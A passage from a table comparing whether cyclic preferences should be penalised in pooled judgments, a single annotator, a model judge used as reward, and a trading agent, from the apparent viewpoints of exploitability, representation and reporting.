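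| Pooled value judgments | No reason, since the pool doesn't trade as one agent | Favours a penalty | Opposes a penalty if the cycle accurately describes the pool | No agreement on a penalty |
| One annotator with a changing criterion | No reason, unless she trades on these preferences | Favours a penalty or one fixed criterion | Opposes a penalty if the model should predict her immediate choices; otherwise, ask her again with one criterion | Representation and reporting can agree on fixing the criterion |
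| A model judge used as reward | Little reason, since cycling may waste training but nobody is collecting fees | Favours a penalty | Favours a penalty only if it improves agreement with the people the judge should represent | Representation and reporting agree if human labels show an improvement |
| An agent that trades | Favours a penalty on the agent's exploitable choices | Favours a penalty | No objection, provided that the agent still reports its client's preferences accurately | All three allow a penalty on the agent's trades |
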